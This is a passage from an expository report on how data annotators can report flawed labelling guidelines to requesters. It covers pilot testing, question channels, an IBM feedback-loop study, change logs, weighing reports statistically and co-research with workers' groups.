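Tseng and colleagues recommend that pilot testers label the same items separately, and that a manager then ask them how they read the rule wherever their labels differ. Their guide allows the project's own managers to act as testers. That is a weak test, because managers know what the data is for and may fill a gap in the instructions without noticing it. Paid annotators from the project's workforce are more likely to get stuck where other annotators will. Their pay should cover the time they spend explaining what went wrong.

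*CrowdWorkSheets*, by Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), is a list of questions for requesters to answer publicly about how they collected their labels. The questions cover how requesters checked that the instructions were clear, how annotators could communicate with them, and how this affected the labels. In the paper's fictional example, researchers who want tweets labelled for toxicity each label 50 themselves first. They then run several small pilots with different wordings, invite comments, and keep the wording that causes the least reported confusion.

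This method can pick the wrong wording. If one version leads everybody to assume that any swearing is toxic, nobody will report confusion, and the researchers will choose that version. They would need to check whether the labels match what the guidelines were meant to say, as well as count complaints. Annotators may also keep quiet to protect themselves. Díaz and colleagues cite evidence that requesters can block workers who give them feedback, without facing any consequences.

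Calibration meetings let annotators compare their labels and discuss the differences. Wan and colleagues describe a study of irony in Arabic tweets in which annotators began with a simple instruction and two labels, "ironic" and "not ironic". On a sample of 100 tweets, their kappa was 0.37. After a discussion, the researchers refined the definition and added an "ambiguous" label. Two experts then labelled the full dataset with a kappa of 0.92.

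The discussion probably helped, since it revealed a missing category. But the second figure comes from different tweets and two experts, who might have agreed more than the first group even under the old rules.

Meetings can also hide flaws, as the "consensus meetings" at GlobalLogic seem to have done when the more forceful rater won. Annotators can guard against this by writing down their labels and reasons before they talk, and somebody should record which rule caused the dispute. Tseng and colleagues advise managers to follow every such discussion with a written summary of any guidance they gave.

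### Direct questions

A chat channel with the requester is the quickest way to settle a doubt. Tseng and colleagues recommend that an annotator ask the project manager directly, set the item aside and carry on with others. The manager should reply within a stated time, such as 24 hours, and send the answer in writing to everyone at once. If only the person who asked gets the answer, she will start labelling differently from her colleagues.

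Not every firm gives annotators a way to ask questions. *Towards a Shared Rubric for Dataset Annotation*, a 2021 scheme for grading annotation providers, marks down those that don't. A provider can earn a "good" if its software collects questions, even if the answers arrive outside the software. This helps the person who asked, but an annotator who later opens the same item may not know that an answer exists.

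Tseng and colleagues make an exception for the many projects in which several people label each item or the task calls for personal judgment. They advise against encouraging questions in these projects, because the answers would skew the results. For example, if the requester tells one annotator out of three that reflected shirts count, agreement among the three no longer measures whether the guideline was clear. But comparing several people's labels is also one of the best ways to find an ambiguity, so this advice would discourage questions in the projects best placed to find one.

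Requesters can get around this by having annotators enter their best label and record any questions as they arise. The requester then answers the questions once all the labels for that batch are in. The guide similarly recommends a debrief after annotators have finished a certain number of items.

### IBM's year with two groups

The most detailed comparison of direct and indirect contact is an IBM study, *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025), which followed two groups of annotators from May 2024 to May 2025. Seven internal annotators worked for IBM and could reach the researchers by email, chat and video call. Forty external annotators worked through an annotation company and could send questions to a company representative, who met the researchers once a week. The researchers sent answers back in batches,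 and the representative decided how to pass them on.

Both groups wrote conversations for testing chatbots that look up documents before answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. For each turn, an annotator asked a question, checked the passages the system had found, searched for better ones and corrected the answer. IBM wanted difficult conversations, in which the system's answers needed correcting and each question led to new passages.

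In a pilot, both internal and external annotators wrote conversations that were too easy. The researchers gave both groups the same advice and several examples of how to make a conversation harder. Internal annotators also discussed the advice with the researchers in virtual meetings, while external annotators received revised instructions. The table gives averages per conversation before and after this guidance.

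| | External, pilot | Internal, pilot | External, main task | Internal, main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Answers the annotator edited | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Searches | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 17.1 |

Internal annotators then reviewed conversations from both groups and accepted 87% of the internal ones and 69% of the external ones. The gap would have been wider if the annotation company had not already rejected 309 of the external group's 800 conversations. If the reviewed sample was typical, only about 42% of that group's original work would have passed both checks. The reviewers also accepted 72% of conversations written by a language model, although these drew on fewer different passages.

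Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that closer contact produces better conversations, but fewer and less varied ones. The pilot results partly support this conclusion. The internal group was already more experienced during the pilot, yet its conversations were no better than the external group's until the feedback began. But experience might matter only when the task gets hard.

Pay is at least as plausible an explanation. IBM paid internal annotators by the hour and external ones for each accepted conversation. Much of the gap in the table comes from conversation length, because more turns mean more answers to edit and more searches. Internal annotators edited 0.92 answers and made 1.7 searches per turn, compared with 0.71 and 1.5 for external annotators.

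The time they took supports the same conclusion. An internal conversation took 60 to 75 minutes on average, and an external one 30 to 45. At the midpoints of these ranges, both groups spent about nine minutes on a turn. External annotators stopped sooner but don't seem to have rushed their turns, which makes sense for someone who earns the same for four turns as for eight.

The groups also differed in experience, as five of the seven internal annotators had annotated for at least five years, while 16 of the 24 external annotators who answered a survey had done so for less than three. The reviewers were judging their own group's work alongside a rival group's, and Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may have favoured their own. Automatic checks offer some support for the reviewers' decisions but don't rule out favouritism, because they found a problem in 74% of the external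 conversations that the reviewers rejected and in 60% of those they accepted.

The evidence about guidelines is more convincing than the evidence about quality. The 40 external annotators never gave the researchers any feedback on the tutorials, despite the weekly meetings. Yet many faults in their early conversations came from problems that internal annotators had already raised, such as how to find a wide enough range of passages with the tool. The researchers used the internal group's comments to improve the external group's guideline and videos.

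Some misunderstandings lasted a long time. In the survey, annotators had to put the steps of a turn in order. All seven internal annotators gave the expected order, but three of the ten external respondents who had each written more than 100 conversations got it wrong.

A small group in direct contact with researchers can therefore report problems for a larger group that isn't, as long as both groups run into the same problems. The IBM employees could find a confusing slide, but because they were paid by the hour, they had little reason to notice that a rule took too long to follow for someone paid a fixed price per conversation.

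The tool also let reviewers attach a comment to a single turn, which helped annotators see what to fix. These comments are meant for annotators, but a requester who finds the same one on fifty conversations should probably check the guideline.

### Settling questions in advance

Some questions needn't wait for an annotator to ask them. *DARS*, the proposal from researchers on automated driving, provides two documents for settling them early. One is a "negotiation card" that the requester and the annotation firm fill in together for each dataset. It has six fields:

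1. what the system and the model are for
2. where the system will operate, and what the data must therefore include
3. ethical and legal limits
4. tools, categories and delivery format
5. quality checks and feedback
6. who owns the guideline, and how it changes

The worked example is an emergency braking system for city traffic. Its card settles the kind of dispute over scooters that Saeeda and colleagues heard about. It defines someone riding an e-scooter as a "rider" and someone pushing one as a "pedestrian", and explains that the software needs to predict how fast each person will move.

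The second document is a template for individual rules. Each rule has the form "When *this happens*, in *this setting*, the annotator shall *do this*, with *this constraint*". For example, when a pedestrian in a city is partly hidden, the annotator draws a box around the whole estimated body, including the likely position of the feet on the ground. The template also requires a reason, a way to check compliance, a picture and a link to the relevant part of the card. The reason for this rule is that the software uses the point where the feet touch the ground to predict the person's path. An annotator who knows this can see that the rule won't work for someone sitting on a wall and explain why.

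Annotators flag images that raise cases nobody foresaw, and engineers discuss them with the annotation firm's team leader in a weekly video call. The annotators don't join the call, so their reports still depend on how well the team leader understands and repeats them.

Nobody has tested DARS on a real project. Its designers applied it to a simplified case based on real safety documents and judged for themselves which of the 44 causes of 18 known annotation errors it would address. In their judgment, the card would address 29 causes and the template 18, including some that both address. Neither document can address some causes, such as tired annotators. Partners in the car industry gave positive but informal feedback. A proper test would compare labels made with and without the two documents.

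The worked example defines pedestrians as people on foot and riders as people on vehicles such as bikes, e-scooters and skateboards, with an extra label for wheelchair users. A baby in a pram fits neither definition. The template makes rules easier to read and question, but somebody still has to think of the cases the rules miss.

### A dated log of changes

When a report does lead to a new rule, the requester has to work out which earlier labels are now wrong. To prepare for this, the sixth field of the DARS card calls for one owner of the guideline, a number for each version, and a record of which version annotators used for each batch of labels. It also calls for retraining everyone after a major new version.

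Tseng and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change to guidelines. An "update" explains an existing rule or adds an example, and shouldn't affect earlier labels. A "modification" changes or contradicts a rule, so everyone in charge of the project has to approve it, and somebody has to correct or discard the labels it affects. Both need an effective date.

The distinction is less clear in practice. Suppose a requester adds the sentence "Reflected clothes count". She may regard this as an update because she always meant them to count. But if half the annotators had been leaving reflections out, their earlier labels are now wrong. Any clarification that annotators needed is likely to have this effect, so it is safer to check how they had been labelling such items before deciding that nothing needs correcting.

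*The Causal News Corpus*, a 2022 dataset of news sentences labelled for cause and effect, shows that revising guidelines during annotation can be manageable. After every round of labelling, the annotators and the project's curator discussed problems and agreed on changes to the guideline. If a major change might affect earlier rounds, the curator found the relevant sentences and reviewed them with all the annotators before changing any labels. In total, they changed 33 labels.

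A useful log entry records what changed, when, why, and what to check. For the missing trams, it might read: "From 9 March, use the new label 'tram'. The old list had no such label. Check all earlier 'bus' and 'train' labels." Without the last sentence, the entry would help future annotators but leave the old mistakes in place.

A log can also fail because people don't use it. Tseng and colleagues warn annotators against keeping their own copies of the guideline, since these will soon be out of date. If changes come every few days, many annotators won't read them all, so a requester may do better to save up minor ones and announce them together.

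### How much weight to give a report

All these channels produce false alarms as well as reports of real flaws. Suppose a guideline has 2,000 rules, of which 5% are flawed, and an annotator flags 30% of the flawed rules and, by mistake, 5% of the sound ones. That makes 30 correct flags (30% of 100) and 95 false ones (5% of 1,900), so only 24% of the rules she flags are flawed.

A rule picked at random has a 5% chance of being flawed. If an annotator flags a rule, the chance is about 25%, so three out of four of her flags are still wrong. If the requester asks a second annotator and she flags the same rule, the chance rises to 65%. If a third does too, it reaches 92%.

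The general formula uses odds, the chance that a rule is flawed divided by the chance that it isn't. The starting odds are 5 to 95, or 1/19. Each flag multiplies them by 0.30/0.05 = 6, and each annotator who considers the rule without flagging it multiplies them by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74.

| Annotators asked | Annotators who flag the rule | Chance that the rule is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24% |
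| 2 | 2 | 65% |
| 3 | 3 | 92% |
| 3 | 1 | 15% |
| 3 | 0 | 2% |

A single report of a flaw means less if two other annotators looked at the rule and saw nothing wrong, but only if they had a reason to think about it. If one annotator out of a hundred reports that the list of labels has no entry for trams, and she is the only one who has labelled a street with a tram in it, the other 99 have provided no evidence either way.

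The calculation also assumes that annotators judged independently. If the second annotator flagged the rule because the first had complained to her about it, her flag adds little or nothing, and the chance stays near 24%. Three hundred complaints from one online group may reflect one person's discovery or 300 separate ones, so it helps to ask people what they had noticed before discussing it with others.

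These percentages are only illustrations. The 30% is within the range that Manam and Quinn found for ambiguities in search tasks, but the figures for flawed rules and false alarms are guesses. If annotators flagged 15% of sound rules instead of 5%, a single flag would mean a 10% chance of a flaw, and flags from three out of three annotators would mean only a 30% chance. A requester can estimate the real rates by checking a random sample of rules, including some that nobody flagged.

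Even a report with only a 24% chance of identifying a real flaw is usually worth following up. If checking a rule takes ten minutes, the requester will spend about 42 minutes for each flaw she finds, much less time than relabelling thousands of items would take. When a report names a specific fault, such as two rules that contradict each other, she can check it by reading the two rules. The odds are most useful for deciding which of several hundred vague reports to read first.

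### What to do with each report

Fixing a confirmed problem may require a new rule, a repair to the data or more training for annotators. Harvey and colleagues match remedies to the sources of bad labels. For errors, they suggest retraining annotators, giving them feedback or removing unreliable ones. For ambiguity and subjectivity, they suggest better instructions or categories. Items that are impossible to label need different processing or should be left out.

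The procedure below combines their scheme with the practices described above. It is a synthesis, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Record the report.** Note the item, the rule, the version of the guideline, and the label the annotator would give and why. Let her set the item aside without losing pay.
2. **Get independent opinions.** Show the item to two or three other annotators without mentioning the complaint. Ask what label the guideline requires and whether any other label would be reasonable. Skip this step if anyone can confirm the fault by reading the guideline.
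3. **Check the item.** If it lacks the information needed for a label, make a *data fix*. Restore what is missing, remove the item, or mark it as impossible to label.
4. **Check the guideline.** If it already settles the case and most annotators understood it, the remedy is *retraining* for those who didn't. If most of them missed or misread the rule, treat it as a flaw in the guideline, even if the wording seems clear to its author.
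5. **Ask what the labels are for.** Someone who knows the purpose has to decide this. If the project needs a single answer and the guideline gives none, gives two, or gives one that doesn't suit the purpose, make a *rule change*. Enter it in the log with a date, and relabel the items it affects.
6. **Keep real differences of opinion.** If the project is meant to collect people's own views, or the requester has a good reason to keep a rule that annotators dislike, make a *recorded disagreement*. Save the individual labels and the reasons for them.
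7. **Reply.** Tell the annotator what happened and why, and send any new guidance to everyone in writing. Then try a new rule on fresh items, because it may have a flaw of its own.

Some reports need more than one of these remedies, and the Indian annotator's complaint about grass and gravel needed two. The missing rule required changing the guideline and paying the team for work that had followed the original. He also doubted that the distinction was useful, which was for the client's engineers to decide. If they needed it, they could have told him why and recorded his objection in case he turned out to be right.

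## Research in which annotators are co-researchers

In co-research, workers help set the questions, gather the evidence and interpret it, whereas in the channels described so far, whoever runs the channel decides what annotators can report and what happens next. One prominent example, the Data Workers' Inquiry, began in 2023 and pays annotators and content moderators, who check social media posts against a platform's rules, to investigate their own workplaces. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, 2025) describes its method.

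### From a questionnaire to co-research

The project is named after "A Workers' Inquiry", a list of about 100 questions that Karl Marx published in a French socialist journal in 1880. Marx argued that only workers could fully describe the conditions they worked in, and he hoped that answering would make them more politically aware. But he chose the questions himself and asked workers only to answer them.

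In the early 1960s, Italian Marxists applied the idea in factories. The sociologist Romano Alquati, who studied workers at Fiat and Olivetti, argued for co-research, in which researchers and workers investigate together and use what they learn to organise. Participatory action research has similar aims. The Colombian sociologist Orlando Fals Borda, one of its founders, wanted to combine academic research, the knowledge of ordinary people and political action.

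The Data Workers' Inquiry started from an updated version of Marx's list of questions. The organisers removed questions about oil lamps and furnaces, added some about mental health and management by algorithm, and ended up with 20, as one of them, Salim Wagner (2025), explains in *Rethinking the Inquiry*. Their co-researchers didn't find these questions helpful. One pointed out that it was pointless to ask colleagues what they earned, because they all earned about the same. In later rounds, the organisers presented the list as a starting point and encouraged people to write their own questions.

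This was a small example of a guideline flaw. The question didn't suit the workplace, and a co-researcher who had to use it noticed. The complaint led to a change because the co-researcher could talk directly to the people who had written the question.

### Four phases

Miceli and colleagues divide an inquiry into four phases, which overlap in practice:

1. **Recruiting.** The organisers approach workers they know from earlier research. Candidates must do data work, either on a platform or for an outsourcing firm, and must have some involvement in organising their colleagues. The organisers explain the risks and go through the contracts in the worker's own language.
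2. **Training.** Workers learn research methods in groups, and each has an adviser, ideally one who speaks the same language. They choose a subject and then interview or survey their colleagues. Each inquiry has a budget, which the worker controls, for paying interviewees, illustrators and others.
3. **Output.** Workers analyse what they have found and choose how to present it, for instance as a comic, a podcast or a written report. The organisers disguise voices and blur faces where necessary, and local lawyers check each piece before publication.
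4. **Dissemination.** The pieces go into a public repository under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. The organisers also arrange events and support the workers' demands.

Twenty-five workers from ten countries produced 21 works between 2023 and 2025. The organisers invited each worker to spend 50 to 70 hours on the project over two to three months, at €35 an hour, roughly what a new academic researcher earns in Germany. Wages for all 25 would therefore come to about €44,000 to €61,000. The organisers' salaries, legal fees and the inquiries' own budgets would add to this.

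Several workers had to revisit traumatic experiences, and the organisers brought in a trauma therapist. Miceli, in *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, writes that she wishes they had done so earlier. According to Salim Wagner, nearly a third of the workers remained anonymous because they risked retaliation for speaking out.

### An inquiry by a Venezuelan annotator

Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan living in Colombia, does data work for several platforms and fits it around a chronic illness and caring responsibilities. She belongs to a network of Latin American data workers who keep in touch through Facebook and WhatsApp. Nobody else in the network formally joined the project, but she consulted the others throughout. Together they decided not to name the platforms or the technology companies that use them, although she published the inquiry under her own name.

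Fuentes Anaya made an animated film, *Life of a Latin American Data Worker*. She wrote the script with her peers, recorded the narration and chose an artist she already knew, which let her oversee the drawings. Fitting the subject into a short film without losing important context was difficult. The film sets the platforms' pay against the state of local economies and covers irregular hours and unpaid time. One of her main findings was that workers depend on their online groups because they have so little legal protection. Afterwards, she and her peers wrote a statement of grievances and demands, which became the basis of her testimony at the European Parliament.

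By contrast, three moderators of Facebook and Instagram posts in Germany named Meta and their employer, Telus Digital, in a podcast despite their non-disclosure agreements, but hid their own identities. They used pseudonyms and distorted their voices, and they spoke German because their accents in English might have identified them.

Fuentes Anaya's arrangement would also suit reports about guidelines, because one person deals with the researchers and the others can contribute without giving their names to anybody outside the group. An annotator who finds a rule confusing can also ask the group whether anyone else does. The Venezuelan workers whom Miceli and Posada interviewed already used groups like these to explain confusing tasks to one another.

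### What the inquiries cover

Most of the inquiries are about pay, safety and working conditions. The Data Workers' Inquiry repository lists two dozen pieces, and their short descriptions mention trauma, low wages, sudden job losses and payment in gift cards. About ten of them cover content moderation.

Two of the pieces on annotation come closest to the subject of guidelines. A film by Yasser Alrayes, a student and annotator in Syria, highlights inadequate training. A video by a Brazilian worker using the name Ruba covers strict control of time and quality, and rules that are not transparent. Miceli writes that the two show a link between exploitative conditions, insufficient training and the quality of AI training data. That is plausible, but testimony can't establish the size of the effect, which would require comparing labels from well-trained and badly trained annotators.

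None of the descriptions mentions a particular labelling rule that was ambiguous or wrong. But each is only a sentence or two long, so the pieces themselves may contain complaints about such rules.

Even if the inquiries contain little about guidelines, that doesn't mean annotators have little to say about them. The organisers recruited people already active in organising and offered them questions about working conditions. Somebody who is short of money and can choose only one subject will probably choose pay. Flawed instructions may not be what bothers annotators most, so researchers who want to hear about them should ask.

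### Writing things down at two firms

In an earlier project, *Documenting Data Production Processes*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2022) did ask annotators about the documents they worked with. The researchers returned to the firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia where annotators had counted vehicles and labelled faces. The project took two and a half years and drew on 33 interviews and five workshops.

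In 2019, the Buenos Aires firm mainly documented annotators' mistakes. It displayed everyone's performance on a scoreboard that the whole company could see. After the researchers criticised this, the firm put Nati, the quality analyst from the petrol station project, in charge of a new system. She asked her colleagues what they needed, and the firm created a wiki for each project describing its procedures, tools and best practices. Some clients corrected the pages and added information.

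The wikis gradually became less useful to the annotators. The main client kept adding requirements, and a team leader called Sole began to wonder who the documents were for. At workshops in October 2021, annotators complained that they couldn't see all the pages, because clients wanted some information kept confidential. The restricted access also made it hard for them to add feedback. Some had not realised that they could look at other projects' wikis, and many didn't think to consult one when they had a question. The annotators suggested an edit history, a glossary, more pictures and videos in the instructions, and letting everyone contribute.

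The firm's managers limited what the workshops could achieve. They repeatedly refused to invite a client. They also turned down a session without managers present, citing scheduling problems, so the annotators had to criticise the documents in front of their bosses.

The firm in Sofia allowed both. By then, annotators in Syria were doing 90% of its projects. One session included three clients from a Nordic university who needed labels for video from heat-sensitive cameras, for a system that would raise the alarm when somebody fell into a harbour. The Syrian annotators had another session to themselves. In a role-play, the clients pretended to be annotators and wrote down many questions they would need answered, about categories, unusual cases and how precise the labels had to be. Any requester could try this before sending out a guideline, although someone who already knows what the data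 is for may miss questions that would occur to someone who doesn't.

The Sofia firm's managers had their own reason to keep records. If a document listed the agreed instructions, a client couldn't later add a requirement that nobody had mentioned. Such a document would have helped the Indian annotators in their dispute over dry grass and gravel.

Miceli and colleagues found that participants wanted documents through which annotators would learn about the task, the team and the pay, and requesters would receive annotators' feedback. The study did not test whether such documents lead to better guidelines.

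### Workshops that changed the labels

Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Data Work*, let people change the labels as they used them. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 activists, journalists and researchers from 35 countries took part in the project, which dealt with news reports of feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. The researchers wanted a collection of articles with good and bad reporting marked, which might one day help software warn journalists when, for example, an article blames the victim.

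The researchers drafted a set of labels from existing advice for journalists and presented it as something to improve. At the first online workshop, 50 people met in small groups to label one to three articles each and discuss them. Participants asked for a label for passive sentences that excuse the killer, which are common in Spanish-language reports. Their discussions of photographs persuaded the researchers to include images in the task. One group found "six other things" that the organisers had missed in an article labelled in advance as a demonstration.

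At a later workshop, a European group found that its labels lacked a category. An article about a trial described a murder in paragraph after paragraph, and one participant wanted to mark this as excessive. The existing label for irrelevant details covered details about the victim, but these were about the crime. The label for sensational language covered how an article described events, not how much detail it gave. Another participant, a researcher, objected that some of the details were useful because they revealed a pattern of abuse. The facilitator concluded that the group needed one label for the kind of information and another for the amount.

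Discussion also changed how people understood the existing labels. In a Caribbean group, one participant had marked the phrase "several machete blows" as sensational. The others argued that naming this weapon also made a poor community look violent, because reports don't treat guns the same way. The first participant agreed, and suggested widening the definition of "othering", a label for language that sets a group of people apart. This fits the prediction that annotators who discuss a guideline will find more of its flaws than those who work alone, but it doesn't test the prediction because no comparison group worked alone.

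Trying to write one set of labels for everybody caused further problems. The researchers had given "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational wording in English. In Spanish, it came across as "crimen pasional", a term that people have long used to excuse such killings. Participants from different countries also disagreed about whether a report should include the exact location of a crime. The researchers therefore held separate workshops in Spanish, with 31 participants, and English, with 14. The Spanish speakers were mostly from Latin America and could agree on a working set of labels. The English speakers came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, and found it much harder to agree.

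Gao and colleagues sought what they call a "tactical consensus", a practical agreement that a group negotiates for one setting and one purpose. They also concluded that more involvement is not always better, because reading about murders is distressing and not everyone wants to help with every stage. After the second round of workshops, 28 people chose to continue labelling on their own, averaging 15.5 articles each. Gao and colleagues recommend letting people decide how much to do, and change their minds as the work goes on.

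Unlike most hired annotators, the participants knew the subject and the purpose of the data, and could criticise the labels without risking their jobs. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that shared feminist commitments made agreement easier. The workshops are good evidence that informed people can improve a set of labels when invited to, but weaker evidence about people who label whatever a platform sends them. It is not yet known whether the new labels lead to a better model.

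### Unions and associations as channels

Workshops end, and most annotators move from project to project. A union or association lasts longer and can collect what its members know about many employers.

*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine et al., 2026) describes a partnership of this kind. Five of the eight authors lead the African Content Moderators Union, and the others work at a Swiss university and an organisation that campaigns for data rights. They met every week for seven months and produced a map of 17 firms, ten of which together had active operations in 43 of Africa's 55 countries. The union members' knowledge was essential because firms change their names and sometimes describe annotation as "call centre services".

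The group also wrote a questionnaire together. The workers adjusted the salary brackets to suit local pay and tested how long the questions took to answer. Of 63 people who answered a question about difficulties at work, 40 (63%) chose unclear job expectations and 52 (83%) chose fear of reprisal for speaking up. The first option seems to have covered both the job in general and its guidelines, so some of the 40 may have had no complaint about any labelling rule. Nearly all the respondents were content moderators, and only 21 out of 81 had labelled data. Still, if most people in a workforce are afraid to speak up, they won't report much through a suggestion box run by their employer.

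Kenya also has a Data Labelers Association, which the Data Workers' Inquiry organisers helped to launch. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that the association wants better pay and benefits, better mental health services and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. In February 2026, it held an event in Nairobi, one of its largest so far, to sign up members and help them tell their stories. Koebler does not list better instructions among its aims, but the association could be a good channel for reports about flawed ones.

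One reason is cost. In the earlier example, reporting the flaw took 83 cents' worth of time and the flaw would cost each of 200 people 50 cents, so no single annotator gained by reporting it. An association of all 200 could pay somebody to write the report for less than half a cent per member. Even with only a one in four chance that the requester would act, the members could expect to save $25 in total.

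An association could also remove names from reports and combine complaints from several intermediaries. If annotators at three intermediaries all struggle with the same client's rule, poor training at one of them is unlikely to be the cause. No single intermediary could discover this pattern, because each sees only its own annotators.

However, a requester has no obligation to answer an association, and members who show the association a guideline may be breaking their contracts. Workers' organisations can also be fragile. The African Content Moderators Union has been unable to register formally, which cuts it off from independent funding. Several of its spokespeople are on industry blacklists, and at least three have no stable job. A requester that wants such reports could make them much easier to collect by giving annotators written permission to discuss its guidelines with a named organisation.

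### Criticisms and replies

The Data Workers' Inquiry recruits people who already organise their colleagues. Miceli and colleagues do this partly for safety, because these workers know the risks and have people to turn to for help, but it skews the sample. For example, if one annotator in ten has lost pay over an unclear rule, and these annotators are four times as likely as others to join a union, then 31% of union members will have lost pay this way. A survey of members would make the problem look about three times as common as it is. The African survey could have a similar bias, since the union distributed it through its own network and 83% of respondents were out of work. Pidoux and colleagues call the survey exploratory and do not claim that it is representative.

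This is a serious objection to estimates of how common flaws are, but it matters much less for individual flaws. For example, a contradiction between two rules exists whether or not the person who noticed it belongs to a union.

Another criticism is that participation can be for show, which Sloane and colleagues coined the term "participation washing" to describe in a 2022 paper on machine learning. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues raise a milder version of this worry in *Power to the People?* (2022) when discussing the Data Card Playbook, a set of group activities for documenting datasets. They observe that participants have predefined roles and very clear tasks, because the main aim is to improve the dataset. They also think such activities can prompt critical reflection and useful feedback.

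By this standard, most feedback channels offer annotators only a narrow kind of participation. That may be enough for someone who wants a label for trams, as long as somebody adds it. It is more worrying when nothing can change, whatever participants say. The Buenos Aires workshops came close to this, because the managers kept clients out and did not allow a private session. Gao and colleagues did change their labels and workshop format. However, they set the pay for later labelling themselves, because they thought participants couldn't influence it much and didn't want to burden them with the question.

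The Data Workers' Inquiry gives workers much more control, since they choose the subject and own the finished piece. The organisers still edited drafts, and Miceli writes that every suggested edit "felt like a small betrayal". According to Salim Wagner, some workers wanted more guidance and were frustrated when the organisers insisted that they make the decisions themselves, so in later projects the organisers offered more suggestions and guided the writing more closely.

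Co-research is also too slow for any company to label millions of items this way. Gao and colleagues say a small team could have defined their task alone and had a platform finish it in a week, whereas their project took months. Splitting the workshops by language doubled the work of organising them, and the researchers were still considering whether they could manage a second workshop in Portuguese.

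But a small group could help write the guideline, and a much larger one could apply it. At IBM, comments from seven internal annotators improved the instructions for 40 external ones. The fees can also be modest. Gao and colleagues paid $60 to each participant in the second round of workshops and $100 to those who also led discussions, or about $3,000 in total. That is 2% of what it would cost to relabel the 100,000 images in the earlier example, not counting months of the researchers' time. The harder problem is that a small group may miss flaws that appear only once in a thousand items, so the larger group would still need a way to report them.

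Finally, political aims may shape the findings. Miceli and colleagues openly want research to build workers' power, and they favour findings that serve workers' interests. A project with these aims is less likely to investigate how many annotators cheat, or how often they fail to notice an obvious flaw. Workers don't always share the organisers' politics. One co-researcher supported free-market policies and criticised socialism, which made the organisers ask whether they had been assuming too much about what workers believe.

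Miceli and colleagues reply that no choice of research method is neutral. They have a point, since companies that sell annotation also publish research about it and have an interest in the results. But the bias in that research doesn't correct the bias in research done with annotators. A more practical safeguard for claims about guidelines is for researchers to publish the disputed rule with a few of the items it applies to, so that people with no stake in the argument can try to label them.
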